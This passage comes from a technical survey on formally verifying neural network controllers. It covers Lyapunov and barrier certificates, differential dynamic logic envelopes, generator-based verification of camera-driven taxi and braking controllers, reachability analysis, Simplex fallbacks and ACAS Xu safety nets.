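Training on counterexamples removes violations at individual states, but the bounds on whole tiles may still be loose, which slows the final check. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the tiles themselves. For each tile, linear bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition. This bound is differentiable in the network weights, so gradient descent can push it below zero. After each pass through the data, they split every tile that is still unproved, choosing the cut that lowers the loss most. The final check by α,β-CROWN starts from these tiles. The loss also includes a term that favors a large certified region. Without it, V could exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would satisfy the condition but certify almost nothing.

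For a drone with six state variables moving in a vertical plane, verification took 49 seconds this way, compared with 1.1 hours for an earlier method based on counterexamples, and the certified region was 16 times as large. With a controller that sees only some measurements and has to estimate the rest of the state, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours and the region was 164 times as large. The tutorial reports a smaller speedup for the same kind of drone, with certified training producing a model that is five times faster to verify.

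#### How far the proofs reach

The two-stage method from 2025 aims for larger regions. Its first stage samples states inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarges the training box to include the states that converging trajectories visit. Its second stage removes counterexamples. The table compares its formal proofs with the other results. Region sizes are areas or volumes in each system's own units, so they can't be compared between systems.

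| System | State variables | Source | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 821 on average | 259 s with training |
| Circular path, quadratic V | 2 | Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 56 on average | 73 s with training |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 58 | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 2,947 | 3.6 s |
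| Cart with a pole | 4 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 306 | 21 hours |
| Planar drone | 6 | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Invariance of V ≤ 0.2 only | 58 hours |
| Planar drone | 6 | Shi and colleagues | 16 times the earlier method's | 49 s |

On the two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a satisfiability solver for nonlinear arithmetic that many earlier studies used. dReal took almost 11 hours on the Van der Pol oscillator and returned no answer for the cart.

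Going from two to four variables raised the time from seconds to most of a day. For the planar drone, the 2025 method proved only that the state stays in the set V ≤ 0.2, by checking a band of width 0.00001 around the set's edge. It also produced a region about 150,000 times as large as the one from certified training, but the evidence for that region is that a search found no counterexamples. For a drone with 12 state variables, longer searches found counterexamples, and the evidence is instead that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

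Certified training proved its result for the six-variable drone in under a minute partly because it treats time as discrete. The continuous condition multiplies the gradient of V by the plant equations, and linear bounds on products are loose. The discrete condition avoids this product because it contains no gradient, but the proof covers only the discretised plant.

A certified region can also be much smaller than the true region of attraction. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a levitated iron ball with three state variables. In a later numerical check, the Lyapunov function V was also decreasing at states well outside the certified set.

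### Proving a safe set of actions once

The control envelope that Teuber and colleagues use separates the physics from the network. They write the system in differential dynamic logic, which can express statements about programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. For a car following another, the statement to prove is that the gap stays positive after any number of rounds. In each round, the car chooses a permitted acceleration and then drives for at most T seconds. A proof covers unlimited time because the number of rounds is arbitrary. It also covers the moments between decisions because a round may end at any point up to T seconds.

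An engineer proves the statement with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, usually by supplying an invariant. If the car is closing the gap at speed v and can brake at B, a natural invariant is that the gap exceeds its stopping distance, v²/(2B). An acceleration a is then safe for the next T seconds if

gap > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B),

because the car can still stop afterwards. With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds, holding the speed requires a gap of more than 11 metres. Accelerating at 2 requires more than 11.41. At 11.2 metres, the network may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate at 2.

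The ModelPlex tool turns the proven envelope into a formula that defines which actions the controller may take in each state. A verifier then checks whether the network's actions satisfy this formula at every state in the invariant.

The formula contains squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built an algorithm called Mosaic. It encloses each nonlinear condition between piecewise linear ones and cuts the input space into regions where the conditions are simple. They call these regions azulejos, after the Portuguese tiles. An ordinary verifier then checks each region. The network is linear on some region around any possible counterexample the verifier reports, so an exact solver can test the original condition there with only the state variables as unknowns. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.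 In the aircraft study, Mosaic needed 19,000 queries, while a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

They report three case studies:

- For cruise control, the tool either proved the network safe or listed all its counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the size of the network and the approximation.
- For a Zeppelin steering in wind, they trained a controller that performed very well on average with random gusts. The analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because certain unlikely gusts could defeat it.
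- For VerticalCAS, with the intruder in level flight, they checked eight of the nine networks, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict". All were unsafe except those for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

The six unsafe networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. Listing them all took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, but the first counterexample always appeared within 1.4 hours. The switch from a climb to a descent described earlier leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only because the exact solver ruled out false counterexamples. The two safe results do not extend to intruders that climb or descend, and a partial search of those cases found failures for both networks.

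These failures don't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft apart. Their forward search covers only the tiles that the aircraft can reach from the starting states under the networks' advice. The envelope check covers every state from which the envelope guarantees safety, including states that the networks' earlier advice might have avoided. It also uses a different model of the pilot's response.

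The largest networks in these studies had 270 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues see the shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time as the main obstacle to further case studies.

### What each route requires

The table includes the tile graph, which also gives a guarantee for unlimited time once its reachable set stops changing.

| Route | Supplied by hand | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
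| Tile graph | Plant equations, starting states, unsafe states | The state never leaves the reachable tiles |
| Lyapunov function | Plant equations, target, form of V, usually a first controller | The state stays in a region and converges to the target or a small set around it |
| Barrier function | Plant equations, starting states, unsafe states, form of h | The state never becomes unsafe |
| Control barrier function | The same, with limits on the action instead of a controller | A safe action always exists |
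| Differential dynamic logic | Plant equations, envelope, invariant and a proof | The state never becomes unsafe, including between decisions |

A Lyapunov function is the only certificate here that by definition includes progress towards a target. It is also tied to one controller. If the designer retrains the network, V may no longer decrease, and the designer has to repeat the whole check, which involves the plant equations. An envelope takes more expert work at the start, but its proof remains valid for any network. After retraining, the designer repeats only the check that the network chooses permitted actions.

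## Controllers that see images instead of states

A network that steers from camera images takes pixel values as its input, and there are too many pixels to tile the input space. An image of only 8 by 16 pixels has 128 of them, so splitting each pixel's brightness range in two would give 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, tiles. Most of those tiles would contain only images that look like noise.

Even when the controller takes images as input, the analysis tiles the state space, because whether a steering angle is right depends on where the vehicle is, and the unsafe region is a set of positions, not images. The analysis must therefore link each state to the images the controller may receive there. Faster computers wouldn't remove the need for this link.

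### From states to images

An exact camera model, such as the one in Tiler's road study, computes the possible images from the geometry of the scene. An image surrogate learns to produce them from examples. A third option is to leave images out and assume a limit on the error in the controller's state estimate.

| Link | Supplied by the designer | Images the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact camera model | Geometry and brightness of everything in view | Images of the modelled scene |
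| Image surrogate | Example images labelled with their states | Images the generator can produce |
| Bounded estimation error | A limit on the error, usually from test data | Any image on which the error stays within the limit |

An exact model gives the firmest link between state and image, but Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that such models don't extend to complex scenes. For example, the image from a road camera depends on the weather, the appearance of the car ahead and everything else in view. Bounding the estimation error avoids this difficulty but only works for controllers that estimate the state before choosing an action. An image surrogate also works for networks that map images directly to actions.

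### A generator for the taxiing aircraft

In the taxi task from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the controller's network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error from an 8×16 greyscale image. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle, in degrees, to −0.74 times the estimated position in metres minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error in degrees.

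To train the image surrogate, the researchers collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft's position ranged up to 11 metres from the centre line and its heading up to 30 degrees from it, all on one 200-metre stretch of runway. They cropped each image, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to the controller's input size.

They used a generative adversarial network, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones and a generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Both networks also receive the state, so the generator learns which images belong to which state.

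The generator has two more inputs, called latent variables, which ranged from −1 to 1 in training. It needs them because the state doesn't include the aircraft's distance along the runway. For the same state, the camera image may show a dash of the centre line or the gap between two dashes, and different latent values let the generator produce either.

The original generator had convolutional layers, which most verifiers couldn't handle, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller, plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Training this network against the existing discriminator led to mode collapse, where a generator produces only a narrow range of images. This one seemed to produce only images of the gaps between dashes. Training the smaller network to copy the convolutional generator's images worked much better, and the proofs use that version.

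### Joining the generator to the controller

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two networks can run as one. With G for the generator, N for the controller's network and z for the latent variables, the combined network is

h(x, z) = N(G(x, z)).

It has four inputs instead of 128. For each of the 16,384 tiles, the verifier DeepZ, run inside a branch-and-bound search, found the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the tile and all latent values, to within 0.0001. The generator often produced flawed images near the edge of the latent range, so the researchers limited both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which left out 36 per cent of the latent range used in training.

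They built the tile graph from these steering ranges and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if the heading error is reasonably small. They also used the graph to derive the 16-second convergence to the centre line described earlier. Both properties hold even if the latent values change arbitrarily from one step to the next, so the proof covers some image sequences that no camera would record, such as one in which a dash flickers on and off.

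### Measuring how well the generator covers real images

The guarantee is only as good as the generator, so the researchers measured its recall, the share of real images that it can nearly reproduce. For an image o recorded at state x, they used a verifier to find the distance to the closest image the generator can produce for that state:

r(o) = min over z of |G(x, z) − o|.

Recall at a threshold r is the share of images whose distance is at most r. A distance of 1 could mean one pixel changing from white to black, or all 128 pixels each changing by about 9 per cent of the brightness range.

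*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* presents recall as a curve over all thresholds rather than as a single figure. The distances were smaller for the generator that copied the convolutional one than for the collapsed one. The copying generator's worst image, at a state near the edge of the operating region, only got the angle of the runway's edge line slightly wrong, while the collapsed generator's worst image was missing large parts of a centre-line dash.

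These distances come from the training images, so they don't show how close the generator gets to new ones. The researchers also compared the controller's behaviour on real and generated images. Its estimates had similar errors on both, and simulated trajectories from nine starting positions looked similar with either kind of image. This comparison is more relevant to safety than pixel distance because it concerns the controller's output, but it covers only a sample of states.

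### Tighter results by joining control steps

Cai and colleagues repeated the taxi analysis with two changes. They bounded the next state directly instead of first bounding the steering angle, which preserves the link between state and action. They also combined two control steps into one calculation, so they rounded to whole tiles half as often.

They first tried adding the plant equations to the network as an extra layer and running α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the plant equations becomes infinite. They succeeded by combining a linear approximation of the plant, and a bound on the approximation's error, with nnenum, which can compute the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network.

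In the original method's analysis, the aircraft could end up in any of 661 tiles. Bounding the next state directly cut this to 383, and joining two steps cut it to 240. The two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of machine time, compared with 51 for one step. But with tiles twice as large in both directions, only the two-step analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

### Emergency braking

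Cai and colleagues also analysed a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The state is the distance to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. A 100×100 grid divides the state space into tiles of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The generator produces 32×32 images from the distance and four latent variables. One version of the controller is a convolutional network that reads greyscale images. The other has transformer layers and reads colour images, which have 24 times as many pixel values as the taxi images.

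Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random states in each tile. They counted a tile as refuted if any of its simulations showed a collision. For the other tiles, they joined one, two or three control steps into a single network, with the linear plant equations as an extra layer. To find which tiles the system can reach from a given tile, they started with the range of states reached in simulation and widened it until they could prove with α,β-CROWN that no state ends up outside it.

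| Controller | Refuted | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The number of proved tiles depends mainly on how much time passes between roundings. The analyses with two steps at 20 hertz and one step at 10 hertz both cover 0.1 seconds, and they prove 384 and 390 tiles. The three analyses that cover 0.2 seconds each prove between 2,859 and 2,892 tiles, although one of them is for the transformer.

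The cause is the same rounding to whole tiles that made the taxi analysis fail at 100 hertz. Each tile spans 0.3 metres per second in speed. If the car loses less than that between roundings, the graph contains a path on which it never slows down. With one step between roundings at 20 hertz, ruling out this path requires a deceleration of more than 0.3/0.05 = 6 metres per second squared. The threshold falls to 2 with three steps at 20 hertz, and to 0.5 with three steps at 5 hertz. The one-step analysis at 20 hertz couldn't even prove that a car almost at rest 60 metres away is safe.

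The car was slightly less safe when controlled at 5 hertz than at 20, with 4.4 per cent more refuted tiles, but far fewer tiles were inconclusive. Joining more than three steps was impractical because each step adds another copy of the generator and controller. The three-step analysis already took 374 GPU-hours for the convolutional network and 3,609 for the transformer.

#### The tiles that CLIPPER settled

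In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues used CLIPPER on the 3,868 inconclusive tiles for the 20-hertz convolutional controller and proved 1,116 of them safe, leaving 2,752 inconclusive.

Nearly all of this progress seems to come from a physical argument that requires no analysis of the network. The controller's output can't fall below zero, and the car loses speed to drag even without braking. If drag alone slows the car by at least a₀, a car at speed v travels at most about v²/(2a₀) before it stops. A tile is safe if its shortest distance exceeds that limit at its highest speed. With a drag of 0.1 metres per second squared, for example, a car at 3 metres per second stops within about 45 metres.

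This argument appears to account for 1,105 of the 1,116 tiles. It assumes the controller never brakes, so it holds for any controller and any image, including a black image from a covered camera. These tiles are therefore also safe on the real car if the plant equations are right, but their safety is not evidence that the network works.

The other two methods bound the network, either one step at a time or over several steps jointly. They appear to have settled 44 and 9 tiles respectively, most of which the physical argument also settles. If so, only 11 of the 1,116 tiles needed network analysis. Akinwande and colleagues expect the tiles that are still unsettled to require splitting on the controller's neurons, which CLIPPER didn't do here or on the competition benchmarks.

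### Images the generator cannot produce

The taxi and braking proofs, apart from the drag argument, cover a loop in which the generator replaces the camera. They establish safety for every image the generator can produce within the chosen latent range, but a real camera will record other images.

Strictly speaking, the proof for the taxiing aircraft will cover almost no real images. The generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and almost any sensor noise moves an image off this surface. The difference between real and generated images can also affect safety. The taxi controller comes from earlier research, which found sequences of pixel noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The proof doesn't rule out such failures, because the generator doesn't add that noise.

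One reply is to measure recall, which shows how far recorded images are from generated ones. This distance can support a guarantee if the controller's sensitivity is also known. Suppose the steering angle changes by at most K per unit of image distance, and every real image lies within r of a generated image for the same state. Widening each tile's steering range by Kr at both ends then extends the proof to real images. But recall measures the distance only for recorded images, not for every image the camera might produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* leaves combining generated images with noise to future work.

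Adding latent variables or widening their ranges lets the proof cover more images. A generator trained on several kinds of weather and times of day could represent them this way. But each added latent variable is another input for the verifier, and a joint analysis of several control steps includes it once per step. Three joined steps of the braking system have 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 inputs, two for the state and four latent variables for each step.

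The braking study describes its generator's four latent variables as having a standard normal distribution, but its analysis allows each to vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall within that range in only about four of every billion random draws. The proof therefore covers little more than one appearance of the scene at each distance.

A run-time check can reject images unlike those in the proof and switch to a fallback, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every possible image. Yang and Rinard's detector could do this by searching for a stored box that contains the image and rejecting the image if it finds none. The overall system is safe only if the check catches every image that would lead to an unproved action and the fallback is safe from the current state. The check may miss an image that looks normal but is wrong for the state. For example, if old paint resembles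 a centre line two metres to the left, the check may accept the image because the generator could produce it at a different position.

### Bounding the estimation error directly

A limit on the estimation error also covers the misleading paint if the error the paint causes stays within that limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models the controller's estimate as x + e, where x is the true state and each component of e has a fixed limit. The error can take its worst value within these limits at every moment.

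Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns a value V(x, t) to each state and time. For the taxiing aircraft, let l(x) = 10 − |p| be the distance from position p to the edge of the runway. V(x, t) is the smallest value that l takes between time t and the end of the period under the worst errors. At the end of the period, V equals l. For a short time-step δ, the earlier values follow from the later ones:

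V(x, t) = min( l(x), min over e of V(x⁺, t + δ) ),

where x⁺ is the next state when the controller acts on x + e. If V is positive at the start, no permitted sequence of errors takes the aircraft off the runway. As δ shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid.

The calculation resembles the backward search on the tile graph, but it stores a distance at each grid point instead of a yes or no. It doesn't accumulate looseness from rounding sets of states to whole tiles or wrapping them in boxes. The numerical solution has its own error, which a strict proof would have to bound.

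Lin and colleagues applied the method to the taxi task with the same steering rule, converted to radians. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight along it, and the analysis covers 20 seconds. They took the error limits from the network's errors on simulator test images. From this start, the aircraft is safe for limits that contain up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors. With limits that contain 99.7 per cent, the analysis finds a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. Each analysis took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

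The other 0.32 per cent is about one image in 310. If the controller used one image per second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have about a 6 per cent chance of at least one error beyond the limits. Such an error might do no harm, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

Even small heading errors matter if they persist. With constant estimation errors, the aircraft settles where the steering rule gives zero:

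0.74 × (p + position error) + 0.44 × heading error = 0.

A constant error of 10 degrees in the heading estimate therefore shifts the aircraft about 6 metres from the centre line. Giving the heading more weight in the rule increases this shift, while giving the position more weight makes the aircraft overcorrect when its position estimate is wrong. Lin and colleagues found failures of both kinds when they varied the two weights, but also combinations that remain safe at 99.7 per cent coverage.

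The steering rule is simple enough that a formula gives the worst error at each state. For a neural network controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the action over all estimates within the error limits around each grid point, then assume the worst action in that range. This is an ordinary tile check, except that the estimation error determines the tile's size.

Their example is a lunar rover that navigates by camera in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until it switches on its headlights. Bounding the network over a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and computing V took another 20 seconds. They used the results to derive how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state.

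In a simpler rover test with a single obstacle, they compared the method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets of states. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV put a box around the set at every step, so wrapping made its results looser over time. However, set propagation can handle systems with more state variables, because a grid for V grows exponentially with the number of variables, as a uniform grid of tiles does.

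## What to do with tiles that cannot be proved

A tile can stay unproved because the network violates the claim somewhere in the tile, because the bounds are too loose, or because no controller could satisfy the claim there. Retraining can fix a violation and splitting the tile can fix loose bounds, but neither helps with an impossible claim, so the designer should find the reason before choosing a response.

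### Finding the reason

The test that takes the least computation is to search the tile for a counterexample, either by sampling states or by following gradients towards a violation. A counterexample confirmed on the original system, as Bak and Tran's were, shows that the property is false on that tile, but finding none doesn't rule out any of the three reasons.

Splitting the tile shows whether the bounds are loose. For example, the vehicle's tile 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 has the reference controller u = −2x, and we can require that the error not exceed 0.15. Tiler's formula gave an error bound of 0.3 for both example networks. The network that computes 3.5x − 3 has an error of 0.3 at x = 0.6, so a single evaluation there shows that it violates the requirement. For −3.5x + 0.85, no sampled error is above 0.1, which suggests that the bound is loose. Halving the tile gives bounds of 0.2 and 0.15, so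 one half meets the requirement. Halving the other half gives bounds of 0.15 and 0.1125, which completes the proof.

The designer can run the same check on the best controller available to find out whether the claim is possible. Even a perfect copy of the reference has an error bound of 0.2 on the whole tile, so a failure at that tile size doesn't show whether the network is at fault.

Some claims fail for physical reasons, such as when the car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. A stopping-distance calculation identifies such tiles. At 20 metres per second, a car whose brakes deliver at most 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so no controller can stop it within 31 metres. The analysis then has to show that the car never enters the tile. For plants without such a simple formula, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute the set of states from which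 some sequence of actions stays safe.

A claim can also be impossible to prove because of how the designer wrote it. If the correct advisory changes from "left" to "right" inside a tile, a network that copies the table can't give a single advisory throughout. Splitting the tile leaves a smaller tile with the same problem. The designer can accept either advisory in that tile, but only after checking that both are safe.

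### Retraining on the failed tiles

Counterexamples can go back into the training data, as they do when researchers learn certificates. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, penalise whole tiles instead. Their example is a rectangular robot that moves and turns in two rooms joined by a corridor. They first train a network to imitate 500 planned collision-free trajectories, then repeat these steps 50 times:

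1. Use interval arithmetic to compute a box around all the states the robot can reach in one step from each tile.
2. Split tiles whose boxes extend too far outside the safe set, and merge tiles that no longer need to be separate.
3. Retrain the network with a penalty for the part of each box that lies outside the tiles known to be safe.

The penalty reaches zero only when every box lies inside the safe tiles, and the safe set is then invariant. The penalty's weight starts at zero and rises each round to keep training stable.

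The table shows how much the computed violations shrank for three networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. A tile counts as failing if its box violates the safety specification.

| Hidden layers | Side below which tiles are not split | Tiles at the start of retraining | Drop in volume outside the safe set | Drop in failing tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 m | 6,990 | 84.6% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 1,180 | 54.4% | 15.3% |
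| 2 | 0.1 m | 5,536 | 30.9% | 9.5% |

A uniform grid at the finer tile size would have needed at least 14,000 tiles. Improvements were larger with smaller tiles and an extra layer, but the penalty weight also differed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect. The original training loss rose by 5.6 to 7.4 per cent because the networks imitated the planned trajectories less accurately.

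Even in the best run, the number of failing tiles fell by less than a third. The method also bounds how far the robot can overlap a wall after one step. This bound covers only the tiles that remain after the algorithm discards those that still exceed the tolerance and are too small to split. If the first step takes the robot outside the remaining tiles, the bound doesn't apply to the second step.

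All tiles share the same weights, so retraining can cause tiles that had passed to fail, and the designer has to check every tile again. Vlantis and colleagues describe an earlier method that trains a separate network for each tile and restricts its weights to ranges already proved safe. The controller's action can then change abruptly where the robot crosses from one tile to the next.

### Removing tiles from the operating region

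A designer can also leave the failed tiles out of the claim, but this helps only if the system provably never enters them. To check this, the analyst marks the removed tiles as unsafe in the tile graph, like everything else outside the operating region, and repeats the backward search. Every tile with a path to a removed tile also loses its guarantee.

Suppose the vehicle's operating region, |x| ≤ 1, has 20 tiles of width 0.1, and the only unproved one is 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6. On all the others, the next state is within 0.02 of 0.8x. From the tile 0.6 to 0.7, the vehicle can move to anywhere between 0.46 and 0.58, so it may enter the unproved tile. The same is true of the tile 0.7 to 0.8. From the two tiles above 0.8, the vehicle can reach the unproved tile by way of these two. One unproved tile therefore leaves five tiles without a guarantee, including itself. The other 15 keep their guarantee,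 because a vehicle that starts in one of them never goes above 0.5.

Sometimes a physical limit keeps the system away from the failed tiles. For example, an operator relying on Bak and Tran's proof for fast own aircraft would have to keep the aircraft in the proved speed range during every encounter.

### Handing control to a fallback

If the system may enter unproved tiles, a trusted controller can take over inside them. The Simplex architecture, a standard arrangement of this kind, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues) applies it to robots and vehicles that rely on deep networks.

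The safety argument needs a set S of safe states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. A tile counts as proved if the network's action takes every state of S in that tile to a state in S. Before each action, the monitor finds the tile that contains the current state. It lets the network act if the tile is proved, and otherwise calls the fallback. The next state is in S either way, so the system stays safe however often the monitor switches between the network and the fallback.

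Separate invariant sets for the network and the fallback controller aren't enough, because the network could take the system to a state that is safe under the network but from which the fallback can't recover.

#### Timing

This argument assumes that the switch takes effect before the next action. If it takes D seconds, the network stays in control during that time, so the monitor has to start the switch earlier. For the braking car, the required gap follows from the car-following envelope, with D in place of T and the network's worst acceleration as a. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared and a worst acceleration of 2, the gap must be 40 metres if the switch is immediate, 42.8 metres with a delay of 0.1 seconds and 54.4 metres with a delay of 0.5 seconds. A monitor that waits until the car enters an unproved tile may therefore switch too late. D has to be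 the longest possible delay, including the time to measure the state and find its tile, because some switches take longer than the average.

#### Recovery

The fallback has to be safe from the state in which it takes over, at whatever speed and heading the network has produced. The set S covers this requirement, but it doesn't ensure that the system returns to normal operation, since a fallback that stops the car and holds it there indefinitely is also safe.

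The fallback must bring the system to a proved tile in finite time before it can hand control back to the network. The network may then steer the system back into the unproved tile, and the two controllers can alternate indefinitely at the boundary. Vlantis and colleagues note a similar problem with filters based on barrier functions, where conflict between the filter and the original controller can create new resting points away from the goal. Returning control only when the state is well inside the proved region prevents rapid switching, but a slower cycle remains possible. Ruling out that cycle requires a proof of progress, such as a Lyapunov function that decreases under both controllers.

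### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

When a network replaces a table, the original table can serve as the fallback. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep only the parts of the table that the network fails to reproduce. They call these parts the safety net. The design works as follows:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
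2. For each box, collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network can issue only those advisories anywhere in the box.
4. If the check fails, store the box and its table entries in the safety net.
5. In flight, first check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table entry, and otherwise run the network.

The full input space has 36.8 million boxes in five variables. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the controlled aircraft and 414 for the intruder, which left 304,000 boxes in three variables. The verifier DeepPoly settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes per network design. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest. At that rate, the exact solvers would need eight months or more for the full input space.

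They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. They don't prove this, and many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow own aircraft.

#### Memory and the share of boxes that fall back

The complete table takes 4 GB. Storing the corners of one failed box takes 24 bytes, and Damour and colleagues report a total of 974 kB for networks of the original design and about 4 kB for each of their two new designs. That is roughly 41,000 boxes, or 13 per cent, for the original design and 170 boxes, or 0.06 per cent, for each new one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a later study from the German Aerospace Center, instead reports 162 kB and 39 kB for the same work, which would be 2.2 and 0.5 per cent at 24 bytes per box. By either account, the new designs fall back in only a small share of boxes.

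The sources disagree more about the size of the networks. The German study gives 122 MB and 218 MB, while Pagetti (2023), who worked on the hybrid design, gives 3 MB for networks that replace the table. Pagetti's figure is closer to the 2.4 MB that Julian and colleagues reported for their compressed version. Even the largest is about a twentieth of the size of the full table.

#### How closely the hybrid follows the table

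Damour and colleagues say their system's outputs will exactly match the table's, but their check allows some differences. In 87 per cent of boxes the table gives a single advisory. In the others, the network passes if it issues an advisory found at any corner, even if the nearest corner has a different one. This probably explains how networks that agree with the table at only 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of grid points can fail in so few boxes.

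The German study instead builds safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by running new networks at every grid point and storing each point where the advisory is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point before choosing an advisory. It matches the table at every grid point, but between grid points it rounds, whereas the original system interpolates.

The HorizontalCAS networks are right at 99.65 per cent of grid points, and the whole system takes up 4.76 MiB. The VerticalCAS networks are right at 97.77 per cent, but the whole system takes up 222.83 MiB, 99.4 per cent of it for stored points. Each stored point uses about 280 bytes, and the study estimates that a more compact format would cut the total to about 20 MiB. Real ACAS X tables would need far larger safety nets, because these two systems cover only a small part of the standard's range of states.

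The check and the network evaluation together took an average of 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS on a desktop processor, far less than the one second between advisories. A timing guarantee would still require the worst-case time on the aircraft's own hardware.

Both designs guarantee only agreement with the table, in different senses of agreement, so both can reproduce the table's mistakes. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because aviation authorities have accepted it as part of the standard. They also compare the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters.

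### What a proved percentage means

The percentage of tiles proved is not the probability that the system stays safe, because a trajectory doesn't pass through tiles at random. In the vehicle example, 95 per cent of the tiles passed. Trips that start on one side, between x = 0.6 and x = 1, still have no guarantee, because the unproved tile may lie on every route to the centre line, while all trips that start on the other side have one.

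The percentage can also hide where the difficult states are. In the ACAS Xu tables, 95 per cent of the advisories at ranges above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", compared with 15 per cent below 5,000 feet. A network can score well over the whole table by getting the distant encounters right. Damour and colleagues found that their networks were less accurate at shorter ranges, which aircraft must pass through before they collide.

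Counting tiles distorts the figure further when their sizes differ. Suppose one large tile covers 90 per cent of the operating region and passes, while 30 equally sized small tiles cover the rest and half of them fail. The verifier has then proved 52 per cent of the tiles but 95 per cent of the volume.

A probability of safety requires a distribution over starting states and disturbances, and a bound on how the closed loop behaves from those states under those disturbances. The probabilistic tile graph for VerticalCAS provides such a bound, given its assumptions about the pilot.

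#### Measuring the safe share of the input space

Some methods measure the safe volume directly. An ordinary verifier returns the same answer for a network with one tiny unsafe patch as for a network with many large ones. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) aims to distinguish these cases and locate the safe regions. Splitting the input space until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe gives an exact answer, but this took 234 minutes for a network with only two inputs.

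ε-ProVe replaces the verifier with random sampling. It runs the network at n random points in a region and labels the region safe if all the points satisfy the property, or unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise it halves the region and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size ε. On the two-input network, it estimated the safe share at 78.5 per cent in 0.4 seconds, compared with an exact value of 79.1 per cent.

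The guarantee holds because, if less than a fraction R of a region is safe, the chance that n random points all land in the safe part is below Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 3,500, that chance is about 2 in 100 million. For one of the standard properties on an ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 safe regions, so the chance that any of them is more than 0.5 per cent unsafe is far below the permitted 0.1 per cent.

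Those regions cover 97.47 per cent of the inputs to which the property applies. The three percentages in this result mean different things:

- The 97.47 per cent is a share of volume, with every input weighted equally.
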